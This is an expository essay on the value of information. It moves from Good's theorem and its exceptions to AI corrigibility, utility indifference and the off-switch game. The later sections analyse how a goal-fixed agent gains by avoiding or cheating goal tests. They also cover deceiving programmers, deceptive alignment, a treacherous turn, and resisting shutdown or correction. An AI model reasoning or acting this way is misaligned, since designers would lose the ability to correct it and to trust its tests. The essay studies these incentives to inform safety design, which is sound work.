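Good's proof also adds up probabilities over the possible results of an experiment. If there are infinitely many, this step requires *countable additivity*: the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurs equals the sum of their probabilities. Some theorists require only *finite additivity*, the same rule for finite lists. Neth reports that Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed that agents with merely finitely additive probabilities can be averse to information.

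For example, suppose the launch agent gives the venture an even chance of being good. Launching has an expected utility of −10, so the agent does not launch. It can look at a machine that displays a positive whole number. If the venture is good, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. If the venture is bad, every number is equally likely, so each must have probability zero even though the machine is certain to display one of them. Such a distribution can be finitely additive but not countably additive.

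If the machine displays the number n, the probability that the venture is good becomes

(0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ) / (0.5 × 2⁻ⁿ + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Whatever number it sees, the agent will therefore become certain that the venture is good, and will launch. By its present probabilities, launching regardless of the number is worth −10, so it would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid looking. Good's proof fails because the probability of "bad and n" is zero for every number n, so these probabilities add up to zero, although the probability of a bad venture is 0.5. The agent can predict which way the evidence will move its beliefs, which would be impossible if these probabilities added up to 0.5.

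*Improper priors*, which statisticians sometimes use for convenience, cause similar trouble. The weights in such a prior add up to infinity instead of 1. Suppose two cards carry independent positive whole numbers, and the agent gives every number the same weight. Ignoring ties, it regards each card as equally likely to have the larger number, so it won't pay 0.6 for a ticket that pays 1 if the second card's number is larger. But whatever number it sees on the first card, only finitely many numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so it becomes certain that the second card's number is larger and buys the ticket. By the probabilities it had before looking, this purchase has an expected loss of 0.1. If it had looked at the second card instead, it would have become equally certain that the first card's number was larger.

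These cases require infinitely many possible results. Suppose the machine could display only the numbers 1 to 1,000 for a bad venture, each with probability 0.001. The agent would then launch if it saw a number from 1 to 9, and looking would be worth about 49.4, almost as much as knowing the truth. The value of looking stays close to 50 for any larger finite limit, but drops to −10 when there is no limit. Since real instruments have finitely many readings, this drop looks more like a reason to avoid such probabilities than to avoid looking.

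### Caution about risk

The agents so far have all maximised expected utility. An agent that follows another decision theory can refuse free information even when it is sure that it will update correctly and will have no doubt about what it has learned.

Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* theory is designed for people who care about how an act's possible outcomes are spread out as well as about their average. In Ye's presentation, the agent starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome, u₁. It then adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

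REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) · (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) · (u₃ − u₂) + …

If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because it weights each improvement by less than its probability.

Suppose the launch agent has the second function and again gives the venture a 0.6 probability of being good. Launching at once is worth −120 + 0.6² × 220 = −40.8, so it holds back. It can run a free test that is right 75% of the time. After a favourable result, the probability of a good venture would be about 0.82 and launching would be worth about 27.3, so the agent would launch. Seen from beforehand, this gives it a 0.45 chance of 100, a 0.45 chance of 0 and a 0.10 chance of −120, which is worth

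−120 + 0.9² × 120 + 0.45² × 100 = −2.55

Holding back without the test is worth 0, so the agent declines the test.

The agent changes its mind because it weights the gain and the loss differently before and after the test. Beforehand, the weights are about 0.20 for the gain and 0.19 for the loss, so the loss, which is larger, outweighs the gain. After a favourable result, the weights are about 0.67 and 0.33. The gain is 4.5 times as probable as the loss in both cases, but the agent's caution applies to the whole range of outcomes, and the favourable result rules out the middle one. This caution doesn't always lead the agent to refuse a test, since it would accept the 80% test, which is worth about 4.6 to it.

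Ye gives an example in which the information only tells the agent whether its choice matters. Its two lotteries pay the same in one of three states:

| | State 1 (1/6) | State 2 (1/3) | State 3 (1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery B | −1 | 4 | 0 |

With r(p) = p², lottery A is worth about 0.28 and lottery B about 0.14, so the agent chooses A. If it learns that state 3 is false, A is worth about 1.11 and B about 1.22, so it switches to B. If it learns that state 3 is true, it gets nothing from either lottery. Finding out therefore has the same result as choosing B, and because the agent prefers A before it finds out, it would rather not know.

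### Probabilities that are not exact

An agent may also have too little evidence to settle on exact probabilities. Defenders of *imprecise probabilities* represent its beliefs by a set of probability functions. The set is like a committee whose members share the same utilities but disagree about the probabilities.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns, each holding ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss decides which urn someone will draw a marble from. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Every committee member gives black a probability of 1/2, so they all value the bet at 1 and the agent accepts it.

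Now suppose the agent can learn which urn the coin selected. If it is the first, some members think all its marbles are black and others think they are all white. The probability of black, which was exactly 1/2, now ranges from 0 to 1, and the value of the bet ranges from −1 to 3. The same happens if the coin selects the second urn. This effect is called *dilation*. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, argue that an agent can sometimes do better by ignoring information to avoid dilation, even when the information is relevant to what the agent is trying to predict.

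The right choice for the agent depends on its decision rule. Under the *gamma-maximin* rule, it chooses the option with the highest minimum expected utility. It will refuse the bet and get 0 if it learns which urn the coin selected, but otherwise it will accept the bet, which is worth 1. It would therefore pay anything up to 1 to stay ignorant.

Good's theorem doesn't prevent this, even though each committee member has exact probabilities, because no member controls the later choice. A member who thinks that all the black marbles are in the first urn would like to bet only if the coin selects that urn, which would be worth 1.5. Another member would like to bet only on the second urn. Each would value the information if they could act on it alone, but the committee decides together, so no member can count on getting the choice they want.

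Bradley and Steele prefer the *non-dominated-set* rule, which rules out an option only if another option is better according to every member. The rule permits the agent to bet or decline after learning which urn the coin selected, so the agent can't predict which it will do. For the member who believes all the black marbles are in the first urn, learning is worth 1.5, 1, 0 or −0.5, depending on the choices that follow. Paying a small amount to remain ignorant is worth slightly less than 1, which is within this range, so neither option is ruled out.

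They prove that this rule never requires an agent to refuse free information. After each result, the agent may choose the act that any given member likes best. By Good's theorem, a member who expected the agent to choose that member's favorite acts would value learning at least as highly as not learning, so no member can be sure that learning would be worse. But the rule still lets the agent pay to remain ignorant, which is odd because the agent could look and then bet exactly as it would have without looking.

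### Is refusing free information irrational?

Anyone who is sure that a rational agent never refuses free information can use these results to reject Buchak's theory and some decision rules for imprecise probabilities. But a reader who finds those views plausible can instead conclude that Good's principle is not a test of rationality.

Peter Wakker made the first argument in 1988, against any theory that violates the *independence* axiom. The axiom requires that, for any acts a, b and c and any event E, an agent prefer a to b exactly when it prefers "a if E, otherwise c" to "b if E, otherwise c". The cautious launch agent violates this because it prefers holding back whatever the result to launching only after a favourable result, but once it has a favourable result it prefers launching. As Ye explains the argument, such an agent can predict that investigating E will lead it to carry out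 the plan it likes less, so it will strictly prefer not to investigate.

Neth lists several others who have used information aversion as an argument against rivals of expected-utility theory. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein wrote that most economists would regard information aversion as "absurd or irrational". Buchak considers it a serious drawback of her theory.

Neth replies that the objection also applies to expected-utility theory. Ann maximises expected utility and still refuses free information because she doesn't trust how she will later update on it. If her refusal is rational, critics can't reject another theory just because it sometimes recommends refusing free information.

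This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Ann refuses because she might make a mistake, whereas the cautious launch agent refuses even though it expects to follow its own theory perfectly. Critics could restrict their test to agents that are sure they will conditionalise and choose correctly. Expected-utility theory with ordinary probabilities passes that test, and Buchak's theory fails it. Defenders of her theory would then have to explain why following a correct theory should lead an agent to choices it can foresee and now disapproves of.

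Bradley and Steele weaken the test differently, proposing that a theory should never make refusing free evidence the only acceptable choice. They began with the premise that paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, but found that every plausible rule for imprecise probabilities sometimes permits it. They kept imprecise probabilities because they think there are strong reasons for them. The non-dominated-set rule passes the weaker test and gamma-maximin fails. They explain the difference by the axioms each rule gives up. Gamma-maximin ranks all options but violates independence, while the non-dominated-set rule leaves some options unranked.

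This position depends on whether allowing an agent to pay to avoid information is much less objectionable than requiring the agent to do so. If someone pays to avoid reading a free report, the fact that they were also allowed to read it doesn't seem like much of a defence.

In a passage Neth quotes, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld write that they know of only one theory that never permits an agent to pay to avoid free data, which is Bayesian decision theory with a single prior that is proper and countably additive. They leave open whether this shows that the theory is uniquely rational or that the test is too strict.

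### Sticking to a plan

The arguments against these theories assume that the agent is sophisticated. David Gauthier, Mark Machina and Edward McClennen have each defended *resolute choice* instead. A resolute agent chooses the plan that looks best at the outset and carries it out even if it would later prefer to do something else.

Resolute agents have no reason to avoid free information. The cautious launch agent could run the 75% test and hold back whatever the result, so it would neither gain nor lose from the test. In the urn example, a resolute agent using gamma-maximin could plan to bet no matter which urn the coin selected. Every committee member values this plan at 1, so the agent would not pay to remain ignorant.

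Ye turns this into a general principle. If an agent is certain that it will follow the best plan available to it, it should prefer the more informative of two free experiments. Ye ranks experiments by garbling, as in Blackwell's theorem, and proves that a more informative experiment always makes at least as many plans available, including plans that involve chance. For example, someone with a 90% reliable weather forecast can arrange to carry an umbrella on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones by taking it with probability 7/8 if the forecast is for rain and 1/8 if it isn't. Someone with an 80% reliable forecast can match those figures by following it, but can't achieve the 90% and 10% that the better forecast allows.

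The principle requires that adding options never makes a previously unacceptable option acceptable. According to Ye, most alternatives to expected-utility theory meet this condition, although regret theory does not. The principle doesn't require evidence to form a partition or the agent to maximise expected utility.

Ye also argues that this principle is stronger than Ahmed and Salow's Conditionality, which tells agents to make their acts depend on the answer to a question when they can freely do so. An agent could satisfy Conditionality by choosing a question with an obvious answer, such as how a double-headed coin will land, so the principle doesn't tell agents to wait for useful evidence.

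The usual objection to resolute choice is that it can require people to act against their own preferences. After a favourable result, the cautious launch agent values launching at 27.3 and holding back at 0, and its earlier preference for holding back seems a poor reason to do so now. Defenders reply that a sophisticated agent does worse by its own standards, since it gives up useful information or even pays to avoid it. Johanna Thoma adds that resolute choice lets a cautious agent align its individual choices with what it wants over the long run.

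Ye stays neutral but follows Buchak in suggesting that the dispute may depend on what an agent is. If an agent is a series of momentary selves with separate interests, an earlier self has no obvious authority over a later one. If an agent is a single self that lasts through time, abandoning a plan as soon as it applies looks inconsistent.

Resolute choice could also help Ann. Ye points out that an agent can be unsure how it will update and still be sure that it will carry out its plan. If Ann were certain to stick to her decision not to bet, she could safely look at the first flip. But Neth's doubts about updating can also apply to resolve, because a stroke that impaired her reasoning might also make her abandon the plan. To be safe, she would need a commitment device that carried out the plan whatever she later believed.

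## The case that an agent sure of its goal has no reason to test it

Ann turns down information because she might misuse it, but she would still like to know how the coin will land. An agent that is sure of its goal may not even want to know whether its designers intended that goal.

### Why the answer is worth nothing

Suppose an agent maximises a fixed utility function U, such as the launch agent's profit. It can run a goal-checking experiment T, with two possible results t: either U is the intended goal or it isn't. Let the states s cover everything that affects profit. The designers' intentions don't enter into profit, so U(a, s) is the same whichever result the agent sees. If the result also tells the agent nothing about s, then P(s | t) = P(s), and for every act and every result

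EU(a | t) = Σₛ P(s | t) · U(a, s) = Σₛ P(s) · U(a, s) = EU(a)

The value of the test is therefore

V(T) = Σₜ P(t) · maxₐ EU(a) − maxₐ EU(a) = 0

because the probabilities of the results add up to 1. If the test costs anything at all, the agent should refuse it.

For example, the launch agent could ask its designers whether profit was all they wanted. Measured by profit, launching is worth 12 whatever they answer, so the agent would launch anyway and the answer is worth nothing to it. Under the goal the designers intended, launching is worth −100 and holding back is worth 0, so they would gain 100 if the agent acted on their answer.

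The derivation doesn't use the probability that U is the intended goal, so the test is worth nothing however likely the agent thinks that is. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) stress in *Corrigibility* that an agent intelligent enough to realise that its programmers meant to give it a different goal still has no reason, by default, to adopt that goal. They call an agent *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) traces the idea to David Hume, who held that reason serves the passions and can't produce them. On this view, an intelligent system uses its intelligence to achieve its goals and doesn't conclude that they are pointless.

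A critic might reply that a truly rational agent would want to know whether its goal was a mistake. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) allows that there may be moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent. This is compatible with his *orthogonality thesis*, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, because by "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A system could be extremely good at planning but lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. The critic therefore needs a richer idea of rationality than maximising expected utility, and some reason to expect a capable AI system to be rational in that sense.

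An agent sure of its goal may still experiment a lot. Soares and colleagues imagine a system that maximises the internal satisfaction of all humans. It would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, because the answer affects how its actions score. It would resist if its horrified programmers tried to turn it off. Their horror is excellent evidence that they meant to give it a different goal, but that evidence doesn't lower the score the system gives to drugging people.

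The test's value is exactly zero only if its result is irrelevant to everything that affects U, and in practice an agent can rarely be sure of that. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an essay on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes an AI that has no feeling of curiosity but has noticed that odd facts sometimes turn out to be useful. It investigates them when doing so takes few resources. Such an agent might likewise ask its designers what they intended, but only in case the answer helped it pursue U. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would also have a reason to ask. The essay argues that a mind without this taste wouldn't choose to acquire it, since useless discoveries would take time away from its present goals.

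### When the designers see the result

So far only the agent has learned the result. Usually the designers would learn it too, and the point of testing a goal is to change it if it is wrong. Suppose the agent's present plan is worth 100 by U. If the agent fails the test, the designers will correct its goal, and its new plan will be worth only 20 by U. The agent thinks it has a 0.3 chance of failing.

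| | Would pass (0.7) | Would fail (0.3) | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Test that only the agent sees | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Test followed by correction | 100 | 20 | 76 |

The agent expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76 if it takes the test, so it would give up as much as 24 to avoid it. In general, the most it would give up is the chance of failing multiplied by the utility it would lose by being corrected. If the corrected plan were worth 95 by U, avoiding the test would be worth only 1.5.

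The agent gives up expected utility to avoid an accurate result, but this doesn't violate Good's theorem, because the proof assumes that the agent can carry out its original choice whatever the result. Here the original plan would contribute 0.3 × 100 = 30 in the cases where the agent fails, but the agent gets only 0.3 × 20 = 6, which accounts for the missing 24. We can describe failing as removing the original plan from the agent's options, much as striking Costello's match used it up, or as leaving the plan available but giving the choice to an agent with different utilities. On either description, the test isn't free information, so the theorem doesn't apply. Bostrom makes a similar qualification in a footnote, saying that the value of information is never negative in the standard model, but that the model assumes agents are not transparent to one another.

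The agent can also avoid correction by passing a test it should fail. A trick that cut its chance of failing from 0.3 to 0.1 would be worth 0.2 × 80 = 16. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent has an incentive to make its programmers believe that U is the goal they intended. A penalty for deception in the utility function doesn't remove the incentive, because the agent still gains from influencing the programmers' beliefs in ways that fall outside the penalty's definition of deception. Soares and colleagues think that a system that searches for such loopholes is already badly designed, even if it never finds one.

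### Goal preservation

The agent's willingness to pay 24 illustrates a general argument about AI systems and their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification unless their designers counteract this tendency. His *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists having checkers added to its goal, because it would then play less chess. Bostrom calls the tendency *goal-content integrity*. An agent is more likely to promote its present final goals in the future if it still has them, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. This applies only to final goals. The launch agent will drop the subgoal of entering a particular market once a survey shows that the market is unprofitable.

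The argument requires the agent to judge the future by the goal it has now. An agent that judged the future by the goal it would have later would welcome a correction that made its goal easier to achieve. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, raise the possibility that intelligent systems might escape their designers' control by switching to such goals. An agent that maximises U has no such reason to switch. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* illustrates this with an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. The AI can correctly predict that if it became a happiness-seeker it would never want to change back, but it still declines to become one because there would be fewer cubes.

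Several philosophers have argued that this reasoning proves less than it seems to. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. That may be right about instrumental rationality, but the agent in the example chooses before its goal changes. At that point, avoiding the test has an expected utility of 100 and taking it has 76, so an expected-utility maximiser avoids the test.

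J. Dmitri Gallow has questioned how general the tendency is. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that randomly chosen basic desires only bias an agent towards preserving them and don't guarantee that it will. *The Veto Variable* replies that an agent can count an early shutdown as a loss without any general tendency, because if its goal takes time to achieve, being stopped early means achieving less of it. The same reasoning applies to correction, and it explains why some agents wouldn't mind being corrected. If the launch agent cared only about today's sales and the designers needed a week to act on a failed test, failing wouldn't affect anything it cared about.

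An agent may also care about several things. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) observes that even if self-preservation serves one of an agent's goals, it may not serve the whole set, depending on what the other goals are and how much weight they have. Suppose the launch agent's utility function included a bonus of 30 for letting its designers inspect it. Taking the test would then be worth 106 and refusing it 100. The agent would take the test, but only for the bonus, and would still have no use for the result.

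It is also uncertain whether advanced AI systems will maximise expected utility. A common argument that they will is that any other agent could be led through a series of trades into a guaranteed loss, which competent systems will avoid. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, replies that the argument fails as stated, because nobody has shown that breaking *continuity*, one of the theory's axioms, leads to a sure loss. The known result is only that an agent that breaks it in a certain way will pay a fixed price to avoid an arbitrarily small risk. Bales thinks that more careful versions of the argument may succeed, and that a system's goals can matter more than exactly how it makes decisions. That seems right here, since a system that only roughly maximised profit would still have a reason to avoid the test, while a perfect maximiser with the bonus of 30 would not.

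### When such an agent wants to know what its designers intended

The designers' intentions affect what the designers will do, even though they don't affect how U scores an outcome. Suppose there is no formal test, but the designers will watch the launch agent at work and correct it if its plan conflicts with what they want. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 that they care only about profit and 0.3 that they also care about customers. Its present plan is then worth 76, as before. It also has a tamer plan, worth 80 by U, that the designers would leave alone in either case.

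Without further information, the agent chooses the tamer plan and gets 80. If it can secretly find out what the designers want, it will use the present plan when they care only about profit and the tamer plan when they don't, for an expected 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94. The answer is therefore worth 14, even though it is only about the intended goal. This is consistent with the earlier derivation, because the designers' reaction now helps determine profit, and the answer is evidence about that reaction.

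Knowing the answer makes the agent better at avoiding correction, and its good behaviour lasts only as long as the designers can correct it. Once they no longer can, the present plan is worth 100 whatever they intended, so the answer is again worth nothing. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes how this might happen during training. A *mesa-optimiser* is a trained system that pursues an objective of its own, which may differ from the *base objective* its trainers use. If its objective extends beyond the next round of training, it may have an instrumental reason to model the base objective and act on it for now, so that training leaves its own objective intact. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. Soares and colleagues mention the later stage, which Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn", when the agent is powerful enough to resist correction and starts maximising U openly.

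An agent may also accept a test that its designers will act on, if refusing would be worse. Suppose designers shut down some agents that refuse, leaving them with 0. Refusing is worse than the 76 expected from the test if the chance of shutdown is above 24%. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives other cases where a system would accept a change to its goals. A defeated military system would prefer a modification that kept some of its original goals to being destroyed, and a very poor system might take payment for promoting a marketer's products.

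Passing can bring rewards too. Bostrom notes that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners can't trust it, so it might adopt the final goal of keeping its commitments and let others verify that it has done so. If the designers would give more resources to an agent that passed, making its plan worth 140, the test would be worth 0.7 × 140 + 0.3 × 20 = 104, and the agent would volunteer for it. But the reward also makes cheating more attractive, because a guaranteed pass would now be worth 36 more than an honest test, up from 24.

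Bostrom's remaining exceptions depend on less common circumstances. An agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. It might also delete part of its utility function because storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth. Only the first exception could make an agent want to discover that its present goal was wrong, and its designers would have had to give it that aspiration.

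### Making the agent indifferent

Designers could instead try to remove the agent's reason for avoiding the test. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI whose motives nobody fully understands and a person ready to blow it up if it misbehaves. The AI would ordinarily try to gain control of the explosives. Armstrong proposes designing its utility function to compensate it for whatever it would lose in the explosion, so that it is indifferent to whether one happens.

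In the test example, the compensation is 100 − 20 = 80. Failing is then worth 20 + 80 = 100, the same as passing, so the agent expects 100 whether or not it takes the test and won't give up anything to avoid the test. The amount has to be exactly right. If the compensation were 60, the agent would still give up as much as 6 to avoid the test. If it were 100, failing would be worth 120 and the agent would try to fail, perhaps by doing something alarming. The compensation must also change with the value of the agent's plan, rising to 180 if the plan became worth 200.

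Soares and colleagues build this adjustment into the utility function. Their agent first takes an act a, and then its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't. It maximises an ordinary utility function U_N if they don't press the button, and U_S + f(a) if they do, where U_S rewards shutting down and

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

The first term of f(a) gives the agent the utility it would have expected without the press, and the second cancels the utility it expects from U_S. Since f(a) is already fixed when the agent sees that someone has pressed the button, it doesn't affect what the agent does next, and the agent shuts down. Before that, the expected utility of each act a is E[U_N | not pressed, a], so the agent won't accept any loss on U_N to make a press more or less likely.

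For the same reason, the agent has no motive to be tested. If the test equipment broke and repairing it lowered the agent's utility by 1, the agent would leave it broken, because it expects 100 without the repair and 99 with it. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent would make no effort to ensure that the machines stopped when someone pressed the button, however much U_S penalised a failure to stop, because f(a) would compensate it for the penalty. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, under which the agent should have no wish to press the switch or prevent others from pressing it, and should also want to keep it working.

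Some motive to interfere remains. The agent acts as if nobody will press the button, so it can gain by arranging for a press whenever things go badly. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an expected utility of 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads. The adjusted utility function then gives it 10 in both cases, so it builds the arm. Similarly, an indifferent launch agent might arrange to fail its test whenever the venture turned out badly. Armstrong recommended tying the compensation to something like a quantum measurement, whose probability the agent can't change. But whether an agent passes a test usually depends on what it does.

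In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke extend the approach to an agent whose reward function changes while it works. Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. Because it earns a reward for each drink, it gives wristbands to everybody. A *corrective reward* when it moves to the bar cancels what it would gain from the extra wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. The designers can do this without understanding the original reward function in detail, which is a considerable advantage if the goal is too complicated to check. But the correction isn't stable, because an agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose any expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope that later work can go beyond indifference to agents that help people guide them towards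 better rewards.

*Causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is a partial solution. The agent evaluates its acts as if something outside its control had set the human's instruction, so it gains nothing by influencing the instruction but still cares how well it would carry out each one. If it gave equal weight to "continue" and "stop", and working brakes were worth 50 units of utility in the second case, it would accept a loss of up to 25 to install them. But *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) points out that this still doesn't motivate the agent to inform the human properly. A launch agent built this way would stop if its designers told it to, but it would have no reason to show them the customer complaints that might lead them to give that instruction.

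## The case that an agent unsure of its goal will want it tested

An indifferent agent accepts correction but has no reason to help its designers decide whether to correct it. Some researchers therefore recommend building an agent whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences and which starts out unsure what those preferences are. Such an agent can do better by its own standards if someone tests its goal.

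Suppose the launch agent wants whatever its designers intended, but isn't sure what that was. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to profit, in which case launching is worth 12, and 0.1 to the goal that counts harm to customers, in which case launching is worth −100. The expected value of launching at once is then 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 100 = 0.8. If the agent asks first and the designers answer truthfully, it will launch only if they meant profit, which raises the expected value to 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. Their answer is therefore worth 10. The agent also loses nothing by being corrected, because correction only moves it towards what it already wanted.

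### The off-switch game

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, summarise this design in three principles. The system's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Researchers call the resulting interaction an *assistance game*.

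Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a simple case in which a human can press a robot's off switch and the robot can disable it. The robot has a plan that would give the human utility U. The human knows U but can't fully describe her preferences to the robot, which has only a probability distribution over U. The robot moves first and has three options:

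- It can carry out the plan without asking, for a utility of U.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can tell the human about the plan and wait. She then either lets it go ahead, for a utility of U, or switches it off, for a utility of 0.

Suppose the human always makes the right decision. If the robot waits, she will approve the plan when U is positive and stop it when U is negative, so the result is max(U, 0). This is at least as large as both U and 0 whatever U turns out to be, so the same is true on average:

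E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected utility of waiting, and the right side is that of the better of the other two options. The theorem is that waiting is never worse than either, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad. This holds even if the robot is highly confident that the plan is good.

The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

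Δ = min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

Waiting gains the benefit of good plans compared with switching off, and avoids the harm of bad plans compared with going ahead. Δ is the smaller of these two amounts because the robot would otherwise have taken the better of the other two options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this reasoning "exactly analogous" to the theorem that information never has negative expected value. The human's decision serves as a free experiment that reveals whether U is positive, and the robot does better by acting on the result. Unlike the indifferent agent, this robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, but no reason to switch itself off.

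### Asking about a hotel

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks her utility from the hotel is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance she will approve, in which case her average utility from the hotel is 30. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18.

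Neth also considers a more confident Rob, which thinks Alice's utility is between −10 and 90, and is therefore 90% sure she would like the hotel.

| Range of Alice's utility | Book now | Ask first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |

The confident Rob still does better by asking, but only by 0.5 on average, because there is a 10% chance that Alice would say no, and her answer would then spare her an average loss of 5. If phoning her made the outcome worse by more than 0.5, Rob would book without asking.

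Asking helps because Alice's answer depends on how much she would like the hotel. If she approved 60% of hotels at random, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the original Rob, so it would book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch pressed at random to a lightning strike, which can stop the robot but gives it no evidence about whether the plan was good.

### Uncertainty without evidence

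Suppose Rob can't reach Alice. The original Rob will book the hotel, as it would if it were certain the hotel was worth 10 to her. It would also book if her utility could be anywhere between −490 and 510, a range ten times as wide, because the average is still 10.

Michael Cohen makes the general point in an online post, *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*. Being unsure of its utility function isn't enough to make an agent act cautiously until it knows more. If it doesn't expect any observation to change its beliefs, it will maximise the weighted average of the utility functions it considers possible. The launch agent does this if it can't ask its designers, and it launches for an expected 0.8.

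Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also start from a well-known result in reinforcement learning. An agent that can't learn more about its reward function can replace the uncertain reward with its expected value and behave exactly as before. The off switch makes a difference in their game only because the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about its reward function.

Cohen therefore suggests that anyone relying on uncertainty about utility should think about *expected information gain* instead. This measures how far the agent expects its beliefs to move:

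G = Σₑ P(e) · Σᵤ P(u | e) · log₂( P(u | e) / P(u) )

Here u is a possible utility function and e is something the agent might observe. G is about 0.47 bits if the launch agent can get a truthful answer from its designers, and zero if it can't ask them and expects no other evidence.

A positive information gain doesn't guarantee that the agent will want to ask. If launching were worth 5 instead of −100 under the goal that counts harm to customers, the agent would launch regardless of the designers' answer. The answer would therefore be worth nothing to the agent, even though it would still provide 0.47 bits.

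Cohen also believes that the total information an agent can expect to gain over time is finite, so the amount still to come must eventually approach zero. Such an agent has the most reason to ask questions early on, and it needs a good idea of what people want by the time it stops learning.

### When the human makes mistakes

Alice has always given the right answer so far, but people often don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch. If a robot is certain what the human wants, any chance that she will decide wrongly is enough to make it act without her.

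To model less extreme cases, they assume that the human makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. She approves a plan with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, she would approve a plan worth −1 about 48% of the time, but a plan worth −40 only about 2% of the time.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting becomes

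Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override)

An override is a human decision that goes against what the robot would have done by itself. The subtracted term is the expected loss from overrides if they happened at random. The other term is positive because the human is more likely to approve a better plan, and π′ measures how quickly the probability of her approval rises with U. A confident robot has a small σ², so it will wait only if it expects very few overrides.

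Making the robot extremely unsure would be a poor solution, because it would have no idea what Alice likes and wouldn't know which hotel to suggest, even if it was willing to ask her. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Making it less certain strengthened its incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many plans to choose from.

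Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumptions about normal distributions and the pattern of mistakes. For any beliefs and any error rates, the expected utility of deferring is

P(good) · P(approve | good) · gain − P(bad) · P(approve | bad) · loss

where "gain" is the average utility of a good plan and "loss" is the average harm of a bad one.

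Neth's main calculation is a special case. Suppose the confident Rob thinks that Alice will give the wrong answer with probability e, whether or not she would like the hotel. Deferring to her is then worth

0.9 × (1 − e) × 45 − 0.1 × e × 5 = 40.5 − 41e

Booking without asking is worth 40, so Rob will do that if e is above 0.5/41, or about 1.2%.

This low threshold is mostly due to Rob's confidence. For the original Rob, deferring is worth 18 − 26e, so it will ask unless Alice's error rate e is above about 31%. If Rob thought her utility was between −1 and 99, it would stop asking once her error rate passed about 0.01%. More generally, Neth argues that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident agent will act without asking.

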